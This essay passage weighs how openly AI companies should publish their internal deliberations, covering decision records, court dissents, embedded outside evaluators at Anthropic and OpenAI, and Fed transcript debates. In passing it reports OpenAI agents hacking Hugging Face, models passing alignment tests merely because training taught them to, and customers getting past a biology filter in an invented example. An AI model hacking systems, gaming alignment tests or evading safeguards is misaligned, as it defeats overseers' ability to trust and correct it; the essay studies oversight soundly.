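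Supporters reply that a company can delay publication long enough to protect sensitive information. This works well for information that becomes less sensitive with time. A planned launch date stops mattering on the day of the launch, and a weakness in a safeguard matters much less once engineers have fixed it. A two-year delay would protect most information of this kind, and many of the people who made the decision would still be in their jobs when the transcript appeared. Training methods may stay valuable for longer, and no delay makes it safe to publish instructions for producing a pathogen, so a company would have to remove some passages permanently.

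Delaying publication also does little to protect a company that publishes alone, since its rivals would still learn how its leaders think while revealing nothing themselves. A law requiring every large developer to publish after the same delay would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against foreign competitors outside its jurisdiction.

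## The case for publishing decisions, reasons and dissents, but not the discussion

A company that publishes transcripts has to delay them for a long time, partly because rivals could learn so much from them. People who take a middle position want companies to publish less, but sooner. They think outsiders need to know what a company decided, why, who made the decision, and which objections that person rejected, but not who said what in the discussion. The minutes that central banks publish within weeks of a meeting are a partial model, since most of them give the arguments without saying who made them.

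### Outputs and inputs

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former regulatory official in the Obama White House, distinguishes two kinds of government information in *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency* (2016). Outputs include regulations, findings about air and water quality, and assessments of risks such as smoking. Inputs cover who in government said what to whom, when and why. Sunstein thinks governments should publish far more of their outputs without waiting for a request, but should be cautious about disclosing inputs.

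He bases this on the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. People can use outputs in their daily lives, and disclosing them can make institutions perform better. Disclosing inputs can bring little benefit and serious drawbacks. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in a Vox article excerpted in The Living Library's *Against transparency*, illustrates the difference with Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, which began publishing what it pays hospitals. The payments are an output, while a record of officials arguing over whether to release them would be an input that few patients could use.

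Yglesias illustrates the drawback of debating in public with an example from a talk by Sunstein. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 debated in secret. James Madison, one of the delegates, believed that public debates would have produced no constitution, because delegates who had committed themselves publicly would have felt obliged to stick to their positions. In private they remained "open to the force of argument".

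The same reasoning fits an AI company fairly well. A hospital choosing a model can use the test results, the known weaknesses of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. It gains little from learning which executive was impatient to launch. Ball and Kokotajlo make a similar distinction in the proposals they published through the Foundation for American Innovation. Under their proposals, a company would disclose that its model had reached a major new capability, but not how. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

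But inputs and outputs are hard to separate. According to a Cato Institute commentary, data a government collects is an output but becomes an input when officials use it to write a regulation. The commentary predicts that the distinction would collapse if officials applied it to themselves. A company could likewise call an embarrassing test result an input and keep it private. Dissents also pose a problem, because staff raise their objections before the decision, which makes them inputs under Sunstein's definition. A workable rule would therefore need to list what a company must publish, including the main objections.

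### How courts publish disagreement

The US Supreme Court publishes dissents in full but keeps the justices' discussions private. Only the justices may enter the room where they discuss cases. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works* quotes Justice Harry Blackmun's explanation that in private, justices can say what they initially believe, "only to be proved wrong by the honing effect of conference".

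Afterwards the justices write their opinions. A majority must agree to everything in the Court's opinion, and any justice who disagrees may publish a dissent. The justices read one another's drafts before publication. On rare occasions, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, a draft dissent becomes the majority opinion because a justice switches sides after reading it. Writing down an objection can therefore change a decision as well as record the disagreement.

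The International Court of Justice works in much the same way. Its judges deliberate in secret, but its statute lets any of them deliver a separate opinion. Jhabvala explains that lawyers have consistently read this as allowing dissents, whether by one judge or several together.

A dissent gives readers the case against a decision in the words of someone who heard the whole argument. The majority knows the dissent will appear beside its own opinion, which makes it risky to ignore a strong point. An AI company could get some of these benefits by publishing a disagreement log.

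Supreme Court justices typically serve for life, however, so they can dissent without worrying about their next job. A safety researcher who signs an objection to a profitable release doesn't have that protection. The Court also decides cases on public material, so a reader can check whether the majority skipped an inconvenient argument. Most of the evidence behind a model release is private. A company copying the Court would have to protect its dissenters and find somebody other than its readers to check the evidence.

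### The Rosenbacke proposal

A proposal from October 2026 tries to do both. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want a named person to own every consequential decision about advanced AI. The company would write a record of the decision before acting on it. The record covers five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
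3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it
5. what happened afterwards

The company would have to add the last entry later. An independent team inside the company, called the supervisor, has the power to halt certain actions and reads the whole record. The public reads a summary confirming that the record exists and stating who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The supervisor keeps the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee can object "without paying a penalty". If the company withholds anything from the summary, it must give a reason and a time limit. The public does learn the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

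The different treatment makes sense because the person who overrides a warning usually has more power than the person who gives it. An executive who expects to be named in the record has a reason to answer the warning properly. The executive may also become too cautious, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. They propose judging the decision separately from its outcome. After a serious failure, a public review would ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. Someone who did all this could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

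The proposal covers much more than releases. A release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and the earlier ones can settle it. If a manager has already classed a worrying incident as minor, the committee that approves the release may never discuss it. So the company would also record choices about which tests to run and how to classify incidents. It would publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result, and how many it stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number that changed is the best indicator of control. They regard a complete lack of dissent as a warning sign, and cite a rule in the Talmud that freed the accused if the guilty verdict was unanimous.

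They also describe how the scheme fails if a company adopts only half of it. If the record can't lead to a correction, a sanction or any other consequence, "the name is decoration". A company might also log a real objection only after making the decision, so the record would show that somebody listened but not that the objection could have changed anything. They expect most companies to respond with text that is fluent, plausible and impossible to check.

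Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to start publishing immediately and alone, while the supervisor would come later, under a contract. Until then, nobody outside the company would read the full record. The public would learn that someone had challenged a decision, but not necessarily what the objection was, which is much less than a judicial dissent provides. The scheme is also untested. The authors support it with fifty older practices, such as audits and aircraft flight recorders, but describe these as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

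### An invented decision record

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a more detailed template. Brandes thinks a good record lets a reader explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it, and derives from this ten questions that every record should answer. They include obvious ones, such as who decided and on what evidence, and some that are easy to forget, such as why the matter was unsettled, what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold.

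The record below is invented. It draws on these questions and continues the example of the ambiguous biology test. It includes the substance of the objection, unlike the public summary that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

| Invented record | Larkfield AI, release of the model Larkfield 4 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to all customers on March 9, with a new filter on biology requests |
| Date of this record | March 4, five days before release |
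| Why the answer was unclear | In one of three tests, amateurs planned a dangerous laboratory procedure better with the model than with a search engine. The other two tests found no difference. Staff disagreed about whether the first test was sound. |
| Rule | Our safety framework requires stronger protections for any model that may give amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. |
| Options rejected | Release without the filter; offer the model only to vetted customers; wait four weeks and rerun the test |
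| Main objection | We should assume the worrying result is correct until we rerun the test. Two days of attempts to get past the filter are too few to rely on it. |
| Reply | The filter should stop nearly all misuse even if the result is correct, and we can restrict access quickly. |
| Who decided | R. Halvorsen, chief executive, against the safety committee's recommendation to wait (three votes to two) |
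| What this does not establish | That the model is safe without the filter, or that the first test was wrong |
| What would change the decision | We will finish the rerun by April 6. If it confirms the first result, we will limit biology requests to vetted customers within two days. |
| Where to send a challenge | The safety committee, which will publish its answer within 30 days |
| Withheld | Committee members' names, to protect them from retaliation, for five years; test questions and known ways past the filter, for security, until the next annual review |
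| Outcome, added June 9 | The rerun finished on April 21 and confirmed the first result. We limited access on April 23. By then, 11 customers had got past the filter. |

Even without a transcript of the discussion, readers can learn from this page that Halvorsen overruled the committee, that the company finished the rerun 15 days late, and that the three members who wanted to wait had a reasonable argument. Rivals learn little about how Larkfield trains its models. However, the votes are only partly anonymous, because Halvorsen and the five committee members know who voted which way.

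The page also says nothing about competitors, so a reader couldn't tell if Halvorsen chose March because a rival was about to launch.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The main objection to the middle position, raised by supporters of transcripts, is that people writing for publication can leave out their real reasons. The Cato Institute commentary gives an example from Ferguson, Missouri, where federal officials restricted more than 37 square miles of airspace during protests in 2014. It took recorded telephone calls to reveal that local officials had wanted to keep news helicopters away.

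Common Dreams (2016) lists other cases in which journalists used internal emails to learn what officials were doing. In one, Michigan's governor had withheld the results of lead tests in the city of Flint. Sunstein could reply that findings about water quality are outputs, which the state should have published anyway. But the public needed the emails to discover that the state hadn't published them.

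Requiring a written explanation doesn't guarantee a useful one either. European Union law makes online platforms give reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and found that 18 contained no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The sample is small. Platforms also issue these statements by the billion, so a company explaining a few dozen major decisions a year could take far more care, although it would also have more to hide.

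Some people go further and alter the records. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. The survey mostly concerned routine operational records, so it can't show how often executives would disguise their reasons for releasing a model, though they would presumably have at least as much motive to do so.

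Supporters of decision records reply that outsiders can check a record against later events if the company wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. Medicine offers some evidence for this. Researchers register a clinical trial in advance and state the main result they will measure, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering one later. Many still switch, but registration lets other people catch the change. Brandes cites one study that found discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes in 31% of adequately registered trials. Another project found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of 67 trials in leading journals.

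US courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, judging a decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those reasons later but can't add new ones. A company that published dated records would face a milder version of this constraint, since readers would notice if its explanation changed after something went wrong.

This only works if readers can trust the record's date. Brandes notes that readers can't distinguish a record written late from a rationalisation, and that a timestamp is only another claim in the record. A company could solve this problem with little effort by depositing the record with an outsider on the day of the decision. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it.

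A trustworthy date helps outsiders check predictions and promises much more than motives. In the invented example, outsiders could check Halvorsen's claim about the filter and the promise to rerun the test by April 6, but not whether Halvorsen was really thinking about a rival. The published reason still constrained the company, because once the rerun confirmed the danger, the company had to restrict access or explain publicly why it wouldn't. For many purposes, that constraint may matter more than what Halvorsen privately thought.

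A published record doesn't help if it misstates what happened inside the company. Brandes rewrote a made-up record of a split decision so that the decision appeared unanimous. The false version read well and passed all four automatic checks Brandes had designed. To catch a falsehood like that, somebody has to compare the record with evidence its writer doesn't control, such as the original votes or the messages staff sent at the time.

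## The case for showing the record to outside evaluators

Some people want companies to open their internal discussions to a few trusted outsiders, who would look for false or incomplete decision records and report publicly on what they found. Training methods and weaknesses in the safeguards would stay secret, and the company's account of its decisions would no longer be the only one.

At the invented company Larkfield AI, an outside evaluator could read what people wrote in the week before the release and find out whether a rival's launch had affected the date. If it had, she could report that without naming the rival or explaining how to get past the filter. Readers would have to trust her, but she would have less reason than the chief executive to omit that influence.

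Confidential material can change an outside evaluator's assessment. In October 2026 METR, an evaluation group that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, published its view of a report's section on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But the private version of the report contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site. After seeing these examples, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the details it had removed.

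### The commitments of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Its first step was to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee and report publicly. Politicians were already alarmed by a string of safety incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Earlier that week, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

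Amodei asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators permanent access and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. According to a passage quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, they would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

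Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same thing on the same day. Several companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) names Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, is looser than Amodei's, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor for a narrow test.

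On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, and presented this as fulfilling the accord. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment will focus on a single training run, although it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Both projects are limited, whereas Amodei promised ongoing access.

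### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team of six METR staff this access. The main terms are:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Anthropic supplies computers and a workspace. |
| Internal systems | The team can use tools and systems at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. |
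| Publication | METR publishes its own analyses of risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require METR to remove material in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls within them. |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say that Anthropic required a cut and whether the cut seems justified, without revealing what it was. |
| Comment on access | METR can say how much access and information it really received. |

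Accounts differ on how Anthropic treats customer data, material protected by lawyer–client privilege, and the internal architecture of its models. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic doesn't share these with METR's team. Begeek lists them as examples of what Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. Both accounts may be true, since the team could still come across such material.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other AI companies and might accidentally leak a valuable design. It thinks the design is usually of little relevance to risk, and staff can share it with explicit internal approval when it is relevant. The six evaluators work under an enforceable contract, which also keeps their work separate from the rest of METR.

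Attackers might also target the evaluators. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In March attackers stole a key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive. METR (2026) explained in a February post that it has six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename. Embedding evaluators may reduce the risk, because they can work under the developer's security controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists this as one of the advantages of embedding.

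METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic also has two lower levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what to share, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish. An evaluator can still learn a good deal at that level. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, the biosecurity group SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months.

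Under the October terms, Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a protected category, so it has more control than the phrase "without editorial control" suggests. If it applied the categories too broadly, METR could say so, but readers still wouldn't see the withheld passages.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to bank supervision. A bank knows more about its own risks than anyone outside it, so supervisors keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The examiners can notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. An AI company similarly knows more about its own risks than outsiders do.

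The comparison is weakest on authority. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and the agency they work for can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges objects that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't delay a release. But bank examiners report mostly in confidence to their agency, so the public may learn more from METR than from them.

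In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI. A law could stop companies from withdrawing evaluators' access when they disliked a report. Anthropic also aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

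### Whether the access covers strategic decisions

Anthropic says it wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", and it hopes that several evaluators will eventually publish their own analyses of its important decisions. But the terms of METR's access, as 春夏冬 and Begeek describe them, don't mention board or leadership meetings, or their minutes. They base that access on what a risk-assessment team can see. Such a team would know about test results, incidents and safeguards, and might know what it had recommended to the chief executive, but it wouldn't necessarily know what the executives said to each other afterwards.

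METR's staff may hear about those conversations from colleagues or find traces of them in internal documents. But the exception for privileged material could hide some of the most important discussions if lawyers took part in them. At Larkfield, a team with these terms would probably learn that the biology test was ambiguous and that staff disagreed about it. The team would learn that the chief executive was worried about a rival only if someone was willing to tell them.

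Other plans for embedded evaluation have a similar scope. GovAI recommends starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI offers its assessors discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", which leaves out the executives who decide whether to release it. Bank examiners, by comparison, routinely read a bank's board minutes.

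So the current arrangements mainly let outsiders check the evidence behind a decision, which is valuable but narrower than showing them the whole deliberation. In one of its October recommendations, METR asked Anthropic to add to its list of risks the possibility that AI systems could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety. Assessing that risk properly would require a little more access, because an evaluator would need to see how people at the company make those decisions.

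### Conclusions that readers can't check

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries about asking the public to rely on evaluators' judgment. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test merely because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. An evaluator who declares a company safe is therefore giving an expert opinion on an unsolved scientific problem, and the industry can't build common safety standards on such opinions without seeing the basis for them.

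Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves whether it had interpreted the evidence sensibly. Rival companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, whereas sharing those details privately is hard for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less than the companies' employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the company.

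This objection applies more to secret evidence than to embedded evaluators, who could produce much of what Cotra wants to read. She accepts that they will have to leave some things out. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it described its methods but withheld its prompts, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The compromise works less well when the conclusion depends on the withheld evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

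Strategic deliberation would be harder still to present in this way. An evaluator can summarise a test so that another scientist can assess it. But judging whether a chief executive took a warning seriously may require knowing who raised it, how long people discussed it and who stayed quiet. Such evidence is difficult to publish without releasing something close to a transcript.

### Dependence on the companies

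METR depends on companies for access, and it openly describes how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR allowed this partly to protect its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

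Gyges considers METR too close to the industry to act as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, and that it has too few staff for the job.

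METR says on its website that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But AI companies also give it free access to their models. An evaluator that lost access to the leading models would have much less to evaluate, even if its donors kept paying.

METR's record offers some reassurance that it isn't too eager to please Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and question framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning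 threshold. Still, readers can see only the criticisms that METR published, and the May pilot shows that it sometimes withholds others.

Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay for evaluations. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work.

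Even if funding improved, a company could still ignore what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on real decisions. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear routes for escalating serious concerns.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Much of a company's deliberation happens in conversation, so an evaluator may have to ask the people involved to learn about it. But under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If a researcher told Apollo that an executive had dismissed a warning in a meeting where nobody took notes, Apollo couldn't report this unless OpenAI confirmed it or there was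 other evidence.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember a meeting or know only part of the story, and a company has some right to stop an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

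The rule does less harm to technical findings, because Apollo can often check an engineer's claim about a model against logs or run its own test. It can't rerun a meeting, so the company's attestation matters most for claims about what its leaders said. The company may also be least willing to confirm those claims. An employee who expects the company to review such a claim may decide not to make it, particularly if only a few people were at the meeting.

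## The case for keeping deliberation private

Supporters of private deliberation think an audience makes everyone in a meeting more guarded, including the people in charge, much as an employee may be guarded in a performance review. They accept that outsiders should hold powerful institutions to account, but want outsiders to judge an institution by its actions rather than its internal discussions.

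### Greenspan's testimony

Alan Greenspan made the best-known version of this argument on October 13, 1993, when he told González's committee why the Fed shouldn't publish its interest-rate discussions. He started from a principle many advocates of openness would accept, that public bodies in a democracy should make policy in the open except where openness stops them from doing the job the law gives them (Greenspan 1993). He thought releasing a tape or transcript would make the Fed's meetings "nearly unproductive", because members would stop speaking candidly and suggesting tentative ideas.

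In other remarks that year, Greenspan said that members tested many new ideas, rejected a lot of them, and often changed their views as they heard more evidence. If they had to worry that the public would soon read their tentative ideas, he said, they would keep them to themselves, and the record would shrink to bland pronouncements. At Larkfield, somebody might wonder aloud whether the company should abandon its new model, and somebody else might ask whether it needs the filter at all. Both questions deserve a few minutes' discussion, but either would look very bad if it were published.

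Greenspan also expected members to stop mentioning information that foreign central banks and private companies had given the Fed in confidence. They might avoid discussing unusual policies too, for fear that traders would react when the discussion was published. He thought delaying publication would reduce this problem but not remove it.

His predictions deserve some caution. In the same testimony, he opposed announcing the committee's instructions to its trading desk while they were in force, but the Fed began announcing its decisions promptly the following year. The political scientists Gardner and Woolley found that releasing transcripts had no significant effect on how much members deliberated, though other researchers have found signs of harm.

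Greenspan himself seems to have had doubts. On the conference call two days later, when he told colleagues about the old transcripts, he complained that the legislators had shown "a very peculiar degree of nonrationality", a remark he probably would not have made to them directly. He also said he was becoming more comfortable discussing the records, because they would show members arguing about good policy rather than for special interests. Todd considers this a strong argument for publishing transcripts. Outsiders know about both remarks only because the Fed eventually released a transcript of the call.

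### What readers would notice

David Mullins, the Fed's vice chair, testified six days after Greenspan. He worried that publication would harm public understanding as well as the debate. Central bankers spend much of their time thinking about unlikely but very damaging events. If the Fed published its deliberations, Mullins (1993) argued, people would focus on the disagreements and worst-case scenarios, which normally have little effect on policy, and pay less attention to more important questions.

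The same could happen to an AI company's safety committee, which exists largely to discuss unlikely disasters. Larkfield's biologist might say that in the worst case the model could help somebody start a pandemic, then explain why she thinks the chance is tiny. A newspaper might quote only the first part. If she expects that, she may not mention the worst case even to her colleagues.

Mullins also feared that members would "speak to the record rather than to each other", and so give new ideas too little attention and settle too quickly on the status quo or the easiest option. Like Warsh two decades later, he thought the real debate might move outside the meeting, so the public could learn less.

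Publishing only part of a discussion can mislead people. In 1976 the Fed considered releasing just the factual portions of its detailed record. According to Todd, Arthur Burns objected that without the deliberation, the committee would appear to sit around and talk about very few facts. A heavily redacted transcript from an AI company could create the same impression.

But people also misunderstand meetings they can't read about. In 1963, Fed chair William McChesney Martin believed many people had the wrong idea of what the Federal Open Market Committee did. He wanted to release old minutes to give the public a better basis for judging it. Several of his colleagues thought the minutes would teach the public little and that releasing them might inhibit future discussions.

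### Changing one's mind in public

Madison feared that holding the Constitutional Convention in public would make delegates stubborn. Elster attributes this stubbornness to vanity in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*. Someone who has defended a position in front of an audience may care more about appearing consistent than about being right.

Elster compares the American convention with France's Constituent Assembly, which began work in 1789 and debated in public. The Americans changed their minds during the debates. In the French assembly's records, which run to more than 20,000 double-column pages, Elster hasn't come across a speaker who publicly changed his opinion, though he says he may have missed some. Most French speakers read from prepared texts. They were addressing the audience and the next day's newspaper readers, so they seldom tried to answer one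 another.

The two assemblies differed in many other ways. The French one was far larger, met during a revolution, and kept interrupting its work on the constitution to pass laws. Elster describes the historical evidence on such assemblies as mostly anecdotal. He thinks it can suggest how secrecy might affect a debate but can't establish whether the overall effect is good.

Elster also identifies a serious drawback of secrecy. Oliver Ellsworth, a delegate in Philadelphia, owned federal debt but no state debt, and argued that the new government should take on only federal debts. Elster suggests that an audience might have shamed him into including the states' debts. AI executives who own shares in their company have a similar conflict of interest when they discuss a profitable release. A closed meeting makes it easier for them to admit they were wrong, but also to argue for their own financial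 interests.

### The deliberative process privilege

US law protects the internal discussions of government agencies for much the same reasons. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request agency records, but under Exemption 5 agencies may withhold internal memos that an opponent couldn't obtain in a lawsuit against them (statute reproduced in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 5*). Agencies using this exemption most often invoke the deliberative process privilege. Its general purpose, according to the US Department of Justice, is to "prevent injury to the quality of agency decisions".

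FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege* says the privilege encourages frank discussion, keeps proposals from becoming public before an agency adopts them, and prevents public confusion over reasons that the agency didn't end up relying on. To use it, an agency must show that a record predates the decision and forms part of the deliberation. The protection ends when the record is 25 years old.

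A 2021 Supreme Court case shows how much this can hide. In 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. Two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule would jeopardise protected species. Their decision-makers didn't approve the drafts, and the EPA revised its rule after further consultation. In 2014 the agencies issued a final opinion that found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts.

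The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the agencies could withhold the drafts. According to the Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, the majority asked whether the agencies had settled on the view in a document, not whether the document was the last one they wrote. The two dissenting justices thought such draft opinions should normally be public, because a draft that finds jeopardy leaves the EPA with almost the same few choices as a final opinion. They wanted a lower court to examine whether these documents had reached that stage.

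An AI company could easily face a case where its safety team drafts a finding that a model is too dangerous, engineers add a filter, and the company judges the risk acceptable in its final assessment. Someone who favours privacy would say that the process worked, since the warning changed the product before anyone got hurt, but a supporter of publication would want to read the first draft to judge whether the filter adequately addressed the danger.

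Critics think agencies abuse the privilege. Unredacted's *The Next FOIA Fight* (2014) calls it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption and complains that agencies are using it more and more. The government has sometimes agreed. In 1993 the Fed's general counsel told the FOMC that the Justice Department thought agencies had overused and misused the exemption.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to private companies, so they don't need its exemption for internal deliberations, and the deliberative process privilege wouldn't protect their memos in a lawsuit. But if a company's executives defend their secrecy by comparing themselves to a government agency, they should accept the limits on the privilege too. An agency can't use it to withhold a final decision, and has to justify withholding a document if somebody challenges it.

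### Open Philanthropy's retreat from openness

Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, initially had much more faith in openness. It generally published a detailed account of each grant, and when it didn't, it linked to a page explaining why. Detailed accounts stopped being the default in September 2016, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

Karnofsky explained that the organisation had confused sharing what it learned, so that others could build on its work, with explaining its decisions so fully that outsiders could understand and criticise each one. It kept only the first goal. It also began avoiding the word "transparency" because it seemed to raise expectations too high.

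Karnofsky spent 70 hours on two posts about AI risk, and many other people spent time helping him. The posts brought him little useful criticism. His views rested on long conversations with experts that he couldn't reproduce for general readers, so they couldn't engage with his full argument. As his organisation took on more complicated projects, explaining its decisions took longer and the responses became less helpful. It came to rely on specialists for most of its criticism.

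Karnofsky also worried about hostile and careless readers. Some would see work on AI risk as alarmist and opposed to technology, and others as overconfident and obsessed with technology. Either impression could make it harder to recruit staff, find partners and get honest feedback from specialists. In some fields, publishing too much could also expose the organisation to harassment.

Open Philanthropy used to write one document that both recommended a grant to colleagues and explained it to the public. It later had other staff write a separate public version, which gave the people choosing grants more time for their main work, but the public version no longer helped anyone inside the organisation. An AI company that published decision records would face the same choice. It could publish the memo its leaders used, and accept that the author would write it with the public in mind, or it could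 write a second document that might not match the first.

The organisation still planned to publish a good deal, including annual reviews, posts about major changes in its thinking, and the date, amount and recipient of nearly every grant. It would share further details with people it trusted to keep them confidential.

For a large AI company, 70 hours is little time to spend explaining a major release. The risk of being misread is more serious, because a bad headline could drive away customers or provoke a lawsuit. But Karnofsky's disappointment with public criticism is only weak evidence that outsiders have little to offer, since he couldn't give them most of his reasons. Specialists may also share a funder's blind spots, especially if they all know each other.

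### Accountability without the discussion

People who defend private deliberation still accept other checks on an institution. Greenspan thought Congress should ultimately judge the Fed by whether it achieved the goals Congress had set. He supported publishing each member's vote and reasons, with a separate explanation of any dissent. He also pointed out that Congress's audit office, the GAO, had about 25 audits of the Fed under way and kept some staff permanently at the Board.

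However, the law barred those auditors from examining the Fed's deliberations on monetary policy. Greenspan wanted to keep that restriction because he thought members might speak less freely if they knew an auditor might read their preliminary conclusions. By the same logic, an AI company should keep embedded evaluators out of its strategy meetings even if the evaluators promised to publish nothing. METR's access to Anthropic is fairly close to the arrangement Greenspan defended, since its terms don't mention leadership meetings.

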